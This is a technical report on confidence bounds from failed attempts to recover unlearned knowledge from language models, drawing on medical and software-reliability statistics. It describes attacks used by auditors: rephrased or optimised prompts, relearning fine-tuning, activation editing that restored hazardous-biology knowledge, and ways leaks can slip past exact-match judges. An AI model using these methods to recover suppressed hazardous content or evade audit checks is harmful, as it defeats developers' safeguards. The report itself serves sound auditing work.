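# Confidence bounds from failed attempts to recover unlearned knowledge

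## Unlearning, recovery attempts and what a run of failures counts

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen part of its training data. In a large language model, the unwanted part may be a person's home address, the text of a copyrighted novel, or instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Deleting the data and retraining from scratch would achieve this, but it is too expensive for models of current size, so developers alter the trained model instead. The usual way to check whether the knowledge is gone is to try to recover it.

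If an auditor makes n attempts to recover unlearned knowledge and all of them fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. This limit holds only if the attempts meet certain conditions, and attacks on language models often don't. The auditor therefore has to decide what counts as one attempt, and how to recognise a success, before calculating the limit.

### Unlearning and the forget set

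*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning formally, starting from a dataset and a model trained on it. The forget set is the part of the dataset to be removed, and the retain set is the rest. An unlearning algorithm takes the original model and returns an unlearned model, which should approximate the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Training that reference model is too expensive for almost everyone, so the working goal for language models is looser. The unlearned model should no longer memorise the content of the forget set and should keep everything else. An auditor who doesn't have the reference model can't compare the two directly, and so has to probe the unlearned model and decide what to infer if the probes recover none of the forget set's content.

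*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of removal. Under "behavioral suppression", the model stops producing the content in response to ordinary prompts, though its parameters may still encode it. "Representation-level attenuation" weakens the internal trace without erasing it. "True forgetting" makes the model equivalent to one that never trained on the forget set, and no family of methods in the survey achieves it. A model at any of these depths can pass a test of ordinary questions, so auditors go on to attack it.

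Many experiments use an invented forget set. TOFU, a common benchmark, consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first fine-tune a model on the whole collection (train it further on this small dataset) to make sure it holds the facts, and then unlearn some of them. A forget set is harder to define for real material. If a developer must remove the Harry Potter novels, for example, it is unclear whether plot summaries on fan sites have to go too. Qiu and colleagues also mention the risk that the original model never fully memorised the forget set. Failing to extract a fact that the original model never learned is not evidence that unlearning worked, so a careful auditor first puts the same questions to the original model.

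### Extraction attempts and relearning runs

An extraction attempt queries the model without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The attacker may ask directly, rephrase or translate the question, or use a program to search for a string of characters that makes the model answer. Putting a book summary in the prompt to elicit the rest of the book's contents also counts as extraction because it doesn't change the weights, though the literature sometimes calls it "in-context relearning".

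In a relearning run, the attacker changes the unlearned model's weights by fine-tuning it briefly, then tests whether the knowledge has returned. In published experiments it often has. What such a run can show depends on the fine-tuning data. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method, includes runs that fine-tune on the forget set for one epoch (one pass through the data) at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ with random seed 42. This recipe is clear and repeatable, but it trains the model on the answers being tested, so good answers afterwards may reflect new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

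*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) avoids this by definition. The fine-tuning data must be disjoint from the target facts, and a retrained model that never saw those facts should ideally not produce them after the same fine-tuning. Requiring the datasets to be disjoint is a weak condition, though, since a paraphrase of a target fact would satisfy it. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for testing unlearning, requires that the relearning data not contain the information needed to answer the test questions, however close its subject is to the forget set. For hazardous biology, one of its datasets is general college biology text that the language model Claude wrote.

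An attacker with full access to a model can also edit its internal activations while it runs. Shankar and colleagues cite an experiment in which this raised accuracy on a test of hazardous biology to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without changing any weights. A record of failed queries and failed fine-tuning runs does not cover such attacks.

### What to fix before counting

The same question arises in the study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a reported success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and ask what researchers must specify for that probability to exist. Their list includes a criterion of success, a distribution over the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack, and a rule for combining several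 tries into one result. Their argument is about comparing rates between systems or methods, but it applies just as well to a record with no successes, because an upper limit on the success rate is also a claim about an underlying probability. They leave out fine-tuning attacks, which they say need a different setup, so the auditor has to write a new specification for relearning runs.

A bound based on failed attempts depends on what counts as one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. For the higher score, the experimenters drew 392 answers to each request and judged only the most promising one, while the lower score came from a single answer to each request. If each answer has a 1% chance of succeeding, 392 draws will include at least one success about 98% of the time, so the two scores measure different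 things. An audit that draws 20 answers to each of 50 prompts has the same ambiguity. It contains 1,000 attempts if the unit is an answer and 50 if the unit is a prompt, and the data don't determine which number belongs in the formula.

The judge is the rule, person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) uses a very exact judge to audit models that had learned invented secrets and then learned to refuse to reveal them. Each secret is a string of 16 characters. The model answers by greedy decoding, always taking the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), for at most 256 tokens. The judge strips out everything except plain letters and digits and looks for the complete secret, matching upper and lower case. It also decodes any eligible piece of text once from base64, a common way of disguising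 text. Anyone can rerun this judge and get the same result, but it can still miss leaks. For example, if a model spelled the secret backwards, the judge would count that as a failed attempt.

This kind of judge doesn't work for facts in ordinary prose. Exact matching misses paraphrases, and it takes some understanding to see that "born in the UK" is consistent with "born in London". Researchers therefore also use keyword matching, word-overlap scores, human readers and other language models; *BLADE*, for instance, reports grades from Claude Opus 4.7. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but poorly suited here, because random guessing among four options is right about a quarter of the time.

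How much a fallible judge matters can be written down. Let p be the true success rate, t the share of real leaks that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The rate at which the judge reports success is then, in the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give,

q = t·p + f·(1 − p).

A run of reported failures gives an upper limit on q, but the auditor wants one on p. Since q is at least t·p, p is at most q/t, whatever f is. False alarms therefore cannot make the limit on p too low, but missed leaks can. If the judge catches only half of the real leaks, the auditor has to double the limit. An audit with no confirmed leaks provides no data for measuring t, the share of real leaks the judge catches. The auditor has to take leaks from elsewhere, such as the original model's answers, and assume that the judge is as accurate on the unlearned model's answers.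 It may not be, since judges have mistaken one model's safe behaviour for harmful compliance while rarely making that error on others.

A success rate is measured over a population of attempts, the attack distribution, and the limit applies only to that population. With greedy decoding, 20 repeats of one prompt yield the same answer 20 times and count as one attempt. If the model instead picks each token at random according to its probabilities, the repeats can differ, but they still test only one wording. For relearning runs, the population might be all random seeds for a fixed recipe, or many recipes with different data and learning rates. Ten runs from the narrower population are weak evidence about the wider one. Attack strength also matters. Qiu and colleagues point out that weak attacks can miss memorised content, while overly strong ones can force a model to produce arbitrary text,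 in which case a "success" is no evidence of memory.

Last, the auditor should fix the number of attempts, n, in advance and report every attempt. An auditor who picks a thousand failures out of a longer log that also contains a leak cannot claim zero successes.

### The terms of probability

A *Bernoulli trial* has two possible outcomes, success and failure, and a definite probability p of success. A sampled answer becomes a Bernoulli trial when the judge classifies it as leak or no leak.

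Trials are *independent* if, for a given p, knowing the outcomes of some gives no information about the outcomes of the others. The probability that all of them fail is then the product of their individual probabilities of failing.

Outcomes are *exchangeable* if their joint probability is the same in any order. If someone thoroughly shuffles ten coins, three showing heads and seven tails, without turning any over, and lays them in a row, the row is as likely to begin heads, tails, tails as tails, tails, heads. These outcomes are exchangeable but not independent, because after three heads the remaining coins must all show tails.

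A *95% confidence bound* on p, here always an upper bound, is calculated by a procedure whose result is at or above the true p in at least 95% of its valid uses. The 95% describes the procedure over many uses, not the probability that a particular bound is right, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016). It also depends on every assumption behind the calculation, including that nobody selected the result because of how it looked.

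A *95% credible bound* is a number below which p lies with probability 95%, given the data and a prior. The prior is a probability distribution describing how plausible each value of p was before the test. Readers often want this kind of direct statement about p from a confidence bound, but two auditors with different priors can get different credible bounds from the same record.

The word "failure" can be confusing here because engineers use the same mathematics with the labels reversed. In reliability testing, the unwanted event is a product failure, and a "zero-failure" test is one in which no product fails. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the technique as well established, typically in mechanical and electrical engineering. In *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023), for example, 29 components must all survive without a fracture to demonstrate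 90% reliability at 95% confidence. In an unlearning audit, the unwanted event is a successful attack, so the equivalent result is 29 failed attacks, which this report calls "zero successes".

### A hypothetical audit

All the calculations use the same hypothetical case. A developer has unlearned 50 facts about fictitious people, each too specific to guess by luck. The original model stated all 50 correctly when asked. The auditor writes one prompt for each fact and samples 20 answers to each prompt from the unlearned model, without greedy decoding. The judge, which we assume for now makes no errors, finds no leak in any of the 1,000 answers.

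The auditor then carries out 10 relearning runs. Each fine-tunes a fresh copy of the unlearned model, with a new random seed, on text drawn from a stated pool that contains none of the 50 facts and nothing that would reveal them. After each run, the auditor gives the fine-tuned copy the 50 prompts again and takes one answer to each. A run counts as a success if the copy recovers at least one fact, and all 10 runs fail.

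| | Sampled answers | Relearning runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of attempt | one answer | one fine-tuning run |
| Number of attempts | 50 prompts × 20 answers = 1,000 | 10 |
| What varies | the fact, and the random choice of tokens | the random seed and the fine-tuning text |
| What counts as success | the answer states the fact | the fine-tuned copy states at least one of the 50 facts |
| Successes | 0 | 0 |

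Neither record contains a successful recovery, but one has a hundred times as many attempts as the other, in groups of 20 that share a prompt. Which success rates does each record rule out? For example, could one of the 50 facts still appear in one answer out of a hundred, or could one fine-tuning run in five still bring a fact back?

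## The upper bound after zero successes: the rule of three and Clopper–Pearson

A run of failures is evidence against a high success rate, because a model that leaked often would probably have leaked during the test, but it can't prove that the rate is zero. The calculation below treats every attempt in the hypothetical audit as an independent trial with the same success rate p. This is a simplification for the 1,000 sampled answers, since each group of 20 shares a prompt.

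### Deriving the bound

One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the success rate were 1%, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 37%. The 1,000 failed answers are therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1% but hardly any against a rate of 0.1%. The auditor has to choose how strong the evidence must be to exclude a rate. The usual choice is to exclude every rate at which the observed run of failures would have a probability below α = 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence.

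The zero-success bound u is the rate at which that probability is exactly α:

(1 − u)ⁿ = α, and therefore u = 1 − α^(1/n).

With n = 1,000 this gives u = 0.30%. With the 10 relearning runs it gives 25.9%.

The rule of three is an approximation to this formula. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05 = −ln 20, which is about −2.996. For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so u is close to 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. The approximation is always conservative: it gives a bound slightly above the exact one, because −ln(1 − u) is slightly larger than u. The difference is noticeable only in short records. After 10 failures, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes ln 100, about 4.6, which raises the bound by roughly half.

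Ten failed fine-tuning runs don't rule out a 20% chance that a run brings a fact back, because at that rate all ten would fail about 11% of the time. One of the 50 facts could also still appear in 1% of answers, since the 0.30% bound applies to the average over all 50 prompts. If the other facts never leaked, that average would be only 0.02%. Taken alone, the 20 failed answers to one prompt give an upper bound of 13.9% for that fact.

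### Clean records in medicine

T. A. Louis published on the zero-success case in 1981, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced the rule to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatal accident. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell another of their examples, about a contrast agent, which is given to patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent causes none in its first 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on its risk.

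That limit is twelve times the old agent's known risk because 167 patients are too few to give a lower one, so it does not show that the new agent is more dangerous. If the two agents had the same risk, 167 patients in a row would escape a reaction 78% of the time, and it would take about 2,000 cases without a reaction to exclude a risk as high as the old agent's. The same caution applies to comparisons of two unlearned models. If all 100 attempts on one model fail and all 1,000 on another fail, the bounds are 3.0% and 0.30%, but that difference comes from the number of attempts and is not evidence that the first model leaks more.

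Surgeons often reported zero deaths or complications from new keyhole operations, so they had a practical reason to learn the rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) collected published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals with no reported case of major blood vessel damage leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits for this complication ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. One report had called the keyhole method "the method of choice" for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues considered such statements premature, or even irresponsible, when they rested on a single study.

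### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The best-known confidence interval for a proportion adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the observed proportion. This method fails with zero successes because the estimated standard error is also zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. McGill University's *the ‘proportion’ parameter (π)* (2017), a set of course notes, shows this for 0 successes in 10 trials, where an exact calculation gives an interval from 0 to 31%. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned medical researchers about the same problem and added that studies with no adverse events commonly reported no interval.

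Clopper and Pearson published the exact method in 1934. It inverts a test, so the interval contains every value of p that the test does not reject. For a two-sided 95% interval, the test rejects a value of p if, under that value, the probability of a success count at least as high as the observed one, or the probability of one at least as low, is below 2.5%. In an example from the McGill University notes, 11 of 20 people return a questionnaire, and the interval for the true return rate is 32% to 77%.

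With zero successes most of this machinery drops out. The only count as low as zero is zero itself, and its probability is (1 − p)ⁿ. In the other direction, a count of zero or more is certain whatever p is, so the test never discards a value for being too low, and the interval starts at 0. An analyst who wants only an upper limit can assign the whole 5% to that side and solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is the equation for u. (Software usually computes the result as a quantile of a Beta distribution, and the number is the same.)

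The two-sided version allows a 2.5% error probability on each side. Its upper limit after zero successes is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, since ln 40 is 3.69. Many statistics programs report this version by default, including GraphPad, whose documentation page *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the interval "really gives you 97.5% confidence" in this case. Both limits are legitimate, but the two-sided one is almost a quarter higher. For the 1,000 answers, one auditor could report 0.30% and another 0.37%, both citing Clopper–Pearson at 95%. The McGill University notes suggest a one-sided limit when the question is only how large a risk might be, as it is in an unlearning audit.

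| Failed attempts (n), no success | One-sided 95% bound (u) | Rule of three (3/n) | Upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

These figures assume that each attempt is a fresh draw from the attack distribution. If the auditor instead works through a finite list of prompts without repeating any, a different formula applies and the limit is lower.

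### How many failures exclude a given rate

An auditor planning a test to exclude a success rate r with 95% confidence needs n failures and no successes, where (1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The smallest such n is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), rounded up.

| Success rate to exclude at 95% confidence | Failures needed, with no success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

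To demonstrate 90% reliability, 29 heart-valve components had to survive. In the hypothetical audit, four more failed relearning runs would have been enough to exclude a success rate of one in five.

Each tenfold reduction in the target rate requires about ten times as many attempts, which soon becomes impractical. For example, On Biostatistics (2017) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that the manufacturer of solithromycin, an antibiotic for pneumonia, consider a study of about 9,000 patients to exclude serious liver injury at a rate of about 1 in 3,000. The blog considered a study of this size infeasible for such a drug.

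A zero-success test is also hard to pass. Suppose an auditor makes 299 attempts to exclude a rate of 1%, and the model's true rate is a third of that. The chance of zero successes is only about 37%, so the model will usually fail the test even though it comfortably meets the target. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a model whose true rate is far below the rate being excluded.

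### What the 95% refers to

The audit puts an upper bound on how often recovery attempts of the kind tested would succeed. The 95% describes the method used to calculate the bound: if the audit were repeated many times, the bound would be at or above the true success rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. The result therefore doesn't mean that we can be 95% sure that the knowledge is gone.

The bound is an upper limit on how often attempts succeed. No finite number of failures can establish that they never succeed, which is what "gone" would mean. If the true success rate were 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 attempts would find nothing about 90% of the time. The bound also doesn't show whether the model's weights still encode the facts, except to the extent that these particular attempts can extract them.

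The 95% is a property of the procedure, called its *coverage*. The website Decision Science News checked the coverage of the rule of three by simulation. In each run, the tester stopped just before the first defective item and applied the rule to the good items examined so far. At all three defect rates tried, the limit was above the true rate in 95% of runs. When the tester stopped halfway to the first defect, the figure rose to more than 99.7%. Real testers can't choose either stopping point, because they don't know when the first defect will come.

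The 95% coverage applies to all audits taken together. Among audits that find no successes, the share of correct limits can be much lower. Suppose that an auditor makes 1,000 attempts on each of 1,000 unlearned models, every one of which has a true success rate of 0.5%. About seven of the models will show no successes, and for those the auditor will wrongly report a rate of at most 0.30%. Nearly all the other audits find successes and give higher limits, so about 960 of the 1,000 limits are correct. But someone who sees only the audits with no successes will see only wrong limits. The probability that a particular limit from an audit with no successes is correct depends on how often models with different success rates are tested, which one has to know or assume.

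The audit does support a more modest claim. It found no leak, and a test like it would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one if the success rate were above 0.30%.

### The risk over further attempts

A small upper bound on the success rate per attempt can still allow a large risk over many attempts. If the true rate equals the bound u, n attempts have a 5% chance of all failing, so another n attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. On average, they would produce n·u successes, or about three. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, explain the rule of three for drug trials by saying that after n patients without an adverse reaction, it would be quite possible to see three reactions in another n patients.

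The upper bound is easy to word badly. *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, a column in the medical journal BMJ, gives "the chance of seeing it subsequently" as up to 0.3% for an event that 1,000 people have not had. That is correct for the next person, but the upper limit on the chance of seeing the event at least once in the next 1,000 people is 95%.

In general, if the success rate is at most u, the chance of at least one success in m further attempts is at most

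1 − (1 − u)ᵐ = 1 − α^(m/n).

After 1,000 failed answers, the 95% upper limit on the chance of at least one success is 3.0% in 10 further answers, 25.9% in 100 and 95% in 1,000. After only 10 failed relearning runs, the limit is 25.9% for a single further run.

An attacker who can sample 100,000 answers would expect about 300 leaks at a success rate of 0.30%, and would almost certainly get at least one. But the true rate may be far lower. The attacker has about a 10% chance of finding a leak if the rate is one in a million, and no chance if it is zero. The audit can't distinguish between these two rates, because even at one in a million, the auditor's 1,000 answers would contain no leaks 99.9% of the time. The 1,000 failures therefore put no useful limit on the risk from this attacker.

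To keep the attacker's chance of even one leak in 100,000 answers to 5%, the success rate must be no more than about 1 in 1.95 million. Ruling out a higher rate at 95% confidence takes about 5.8 million failed attempts. For an attack of any size, the test must be ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58, times as long as the attack. Accepting a 50% chance of a leak lowers this ratio to about 4.3, but that risk would be unreasonable for most kinds of dangerous knowledge. An auditor who reports u should therefore also say how many attempts a realistic attacker could make.

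### The limits of failure-free testing in software

Engineers who certify safety-critical software had met this problem by the early 1990s. For civil aircraft, the most often quoted requirement was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that makes such a strict requirement reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies so many hours over 30 years that, even at this rate, the chance of at least one such failure is about one in ten.

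Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long it would take to demonstrate such a rate by testing. They used the model behind the zero-success bound, in which each input in a sequence has the same probability p of causing a failure, so the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would shorten this to 114 years. They concluded that measuring a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would take more than 10⁸ hours of testing. By the rule of three, excluding rates above 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95% confidence takes 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years on a single machine.

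Littlewood and Strigini preferred to calculate the probability of a future failure directly, starting from the observer's prior beliefs. If the observer begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. At u, the highest failure rate that the test does not exclude, that chance is 5%. The 50% figure is higher because it is an average over all rates. Neither figure gives much assurance to someone who has tested the software for a thousand hours and needs it to run for a million.

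Strong prior beliefs can close the gap, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the software must have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and the test consists of a thousand hours without failure. To conclude that the software meets the requirement, an observer must believe before the test that it has close to an even chance of lasting that long. Littlewood and Strigini add that the Bayesian and classical approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with extremely strong beliefs. They therefore attribute the problem to a shortage of evidence, which better statistics could not fix.

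One response is to stop claiming very low rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that set 10⁻⁴ per demand as the lowest failure probability anyone could assume for safety-critical software, however good it seemed. By the zero-success formula, supporting even 10⁻⁴ takes almost 30,000 failure-free demands.

Sampling answers from a language model is much cheaper than flying an aeroplane, so an auditor can reach lower rates than these engineers could. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month in service and testers can run one in a tenth of a second, testing would take an expected 16 days instead of a million years. An auditor has a similar speed advantage over an attacker who has to go through a company's service and can send only a few hundred queries a day. The advantage disappears if the attacker has downloaded the weights, because both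 can then sample at the same speed, and the auditor needs 58 answers for each of the attacker's. A judge also has to check each of the auditor's answers, and Butler and Finelli noted that deciding whether a program's output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

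## Beta-posterior bounds and their dependence on the prior

Someone deciding whether to release a particular model usually wants to know the probability that the success rate is below some value, given that every attempt failed. A credible bound gives this probability, unlike the zero-success bound u, but it depends on the prior, and the choice of prior matters more than usual after zero successes.

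### De Finetti's theorem

In 1931, the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti gave the standard justification for treating p as a fixed but unknown number with a probability distribution. Suppose the auditor judges the attempts to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, and would still do so however many more attempts followed. De Finetti proved that the auditor's probabilities must then be the same as if one success rate p governed every attempt, the attempts were independent given p, and a probability distribution described the auditor's uncertainty about p. That distribution is the prior, and the probability of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over it.

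De Finetti did not believe that p was a real property of the world. In *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (Scientific American, 2024), David Spiegelhalter recalls that de Finetti's main book opens by denying that probability exists. An auditor doesn't have to settle whether p exists, because under de Finetti's theorem anyone who accepts exchangeability has to reason as if it did.

Exchangeable attempts are not independent unless p is already known. The forum post *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* illustrates the difference with marbles drawn from an urn. If the draws were independent, a hundred red marbles in a row would be no reason to expect another. Likewise, a thousand failed attempts give an auditor evidence about the next one only because p is uncertain.

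The theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever. Drawing both marbles from a bag with one red and one black gives an exchangeable pair, but there is no third draw, and no fixed p reproduces the certainty that the second marble differs from the first. An auditor who works through a finite list of prompts without repeats also has a sequence that must end. Diaconis and Freedman showed in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) that, for k attempts from an exchangeable sequence of length N, some prior on p gives every event the right probability to within 4k/N. With 100 prompts from a pool of 100,000, the error is at most 0.4 percentage points. With 100 from a pool of 1,000, the bound is 40 points, which is nearly useless.

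An auditor can always sample more answers, so the hypothetical audit meets this condition. Exchangeability is harder to defend, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and an attacker may choose each attempt based on the previous one. The calculations below do not account for either problem.

### Updating the prior after n failures

The usual prior for a success rate is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to

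pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹,

with mean a/(a + b). By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density is proportional to the prior density multiplied by the probability of the data, which for n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The product is

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻¹,

so the posterior is Beta(a, b + n). Its 95th percentile is the 95% credible bound.

The failures increase b and leave a unchanged. The parameter a determines how the density behaves near zero. If a is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, and if a is exactly 1, it stays finite. The prior matters so much here because only a success would change a, so the auditor's initial assumption about very small success rates remains after any number of failures.

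Statisticians have proposed several priors for people who want to assume as little as possible:

- The *uniform* prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of p as equally plausible. Laplace used it in 1774.
- The *Jeffreys* prior, Beta(½, ½), comes from a general rule by Harold Jeffreys that gives consistent answers whatever scale one uses for p. Its density is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1.
- *Beta(1, 0)* reproduces the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound exactly. It is improper, meaning that the area under its density is infinite, but a single failure turns it into the uniform distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound after n failures is therefore the credible bound of someone who started from a uniform prior and ignored one failure.
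- *Haldane's* prior, Beta(0, 0), named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, is improper too. After n failures, its density is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹/p, and the area under this curve near zero is still infinite. There is no posterior distribution, and so no bound, until at least one attempt succeeds.

| Prior | 95% bound, n = 10 | n = 300 | n = 1,000 | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 23.8% | 0.99% | 0.30% | 1/(n + 2) |
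| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 17.1% | 0.64% | 0.19% | 1/(2n + 2) |
| Beta(1, 0), matching Clopper–Pearson | 25.9% | 0.99% | 0.30% | 1/(n + 1) |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | none | none | none | none |

More data normally makes the choice among such priors unimportant. The uniform and Clopper–Pearson bounds do converge as failures accumulate, but the Jeffreys bound remains about a third lower than both, even after a million failures. Setting the prior's parameter *a* closer to zero lowers the bound further, and Winkler and colleagues showed that this can make it arbitrarily small. They concluded that such an analysis is not objective when the standard "noninformative" priors disagree so much.

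Statisticians don't agree on a default either. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the two-sided Jeffreys interval as one of two good choices for small samples. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior. They find that, of the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one by Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three.

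For an upper limit after zero successes, the uniform prior has the practical advantage that its bound is also very nearly a confidence bound. In audits of 300 attempts, its bound of 0.99% is too low at most about 5% of the time. An auditor who uses Jeffreys to get the lower figure of 0.64% gives up that protection. If the true success rate is just above 0.64%, an audit has about a 15% chance of finding no success, in which case the Jeffreys bound is too low.

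### Predicting further attempts

A posterior also gives the probability that the next m attempts will all fail. For the uniform prior this needs no calculus. Imagine that each attempt draws a random number between 0 and 1 and succeeds if the number is below p. Under the uniform prior, p is itself just another such random number. If n attempts have failed, p is the smallest of n + 1 numbers. The next m attempts will also fail if p is the smallest of all n + m + 1. Before the test, these two events had probabilities 1/(n + 1) and 1/(n + m + 1), so the probability of the second given the first is

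(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With m = 1, this is Laplace's *rule of succession*. The next attempt fails with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) and succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2), which is the posterior mean. After the 1,000 failed answers, the next answer has about a 0.1% chance of being a leak. After the 10 failed relearning runs, an eleventh has an 8.3% chance of bringing a fact back.

When m = n, the probability is just over one half, as in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation for software. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan, who calculated that after 100 cases without an exception, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 also having none. De Morgan accepted the mathematics but called the result "at variance with all our notions". He thought our greater confidence in such cases came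 from other knowledge, such as a belief that nature follows laws.

After n failed attempts, the 95% upper limit on the number of successes in the next n attempts is four, assuming a uniform prior and large n. The chance of at least j successes is roughly 1 in 2ʲ, so the probability of exceeding three is about 6%, which is too high for a 95% limit. Tuyl and colleagues identify inferring a limit of three from the upper bound of 3/n on the rate as a mistaken extension of the rule of three.

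These predictions also depend on the prior. After the same 1,000 failures, the chance that another 1,000 answers all fail is 50% under the uniform prior and 71% under the Jeffreys prior. The ratio between the two probabilities grows as an attacker draws more answers. The chance of drawing 100,000 further answers without a leak is 1% under the uniform prior and 10% under Jeffreys.

### Informative priors

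Winkler and colleagues argue that the prior should reflect what is already known. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half of their probability on rates above 50%, which no doctor would believe of a serious drug reaction. For the new contrast agent, they suggest a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's known risk, and a 95% chance that the new risk is below five times that. Beta(0.042, 27.96) fits both judgments. After 167 patients without a reaction, it gives a 95% credible bound of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. When they varied the strength of the prior widely while keeping its mean fixed, the bound never exceeded 0.4%.

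Together, the two judgments imply a prior with a = 0.042, which puts most of the probability extremely close to zero. Before anyone has treated a patient, this prior gives even odds that the risk is below about two in a billion. A doctor who agreed with the mean and the 95% limit might well reject that. An auditor who fits a Beta prior to expert judgments should therefore check what it implies about very small rates, because failures never change a and the data will not correct the prior there.

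Winkler and colleagues also object to using an upper bound as a cautious estimate. The newborn daughter of Smith, one of the three, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate. If that rate is set to the rule of three's upper limit, her chance of having the disorder is just under 2%, compared with 5.3% if it is set to the posterior mean from a prior based on expert advice. A high estimate of the false-positive rate therefore makes it too easy to dismiss a positive result. An unlearning auditor could make the same mistake with the judge. If the judge wrongly flags none of 1,000 harmless answers, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 0.30%, and an auditor who takes this as the actual rate will be too ready to treat the next flagged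 answer as a false alarm.

Some risk analysts prefer a single best estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) after zero events in n trials, an approximation to the estimate that minimises the largest expected error. For the 1,000 answers this gives 0.04%, close to the Jeffreys posterior mean of 0.05%. They point out that the more upper limits an analyst combines, the more pessimistic the result becomes, and that decision-makers comparing two procedures need figures calculated in the same way.

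Their own example shows the danger of such comparisons. Nationally, 1% of sepsis cases end in a preventable death. A hospital changes its procedures and then has no preventable deaths among 50 sepsis patients. The formula gives 0.8%, and they take this to suggest an improvement. But if the hospital's risk were still 1%, it would have no preventable deaths among 50 patients about 60% of the time. The estimate falls below 1% after any 41 patients without a preventable death. In the same way, a developer could appear to show that a new unlearning method beats an old one by running enough attempts to push 2/(5n) below the old method's rate.

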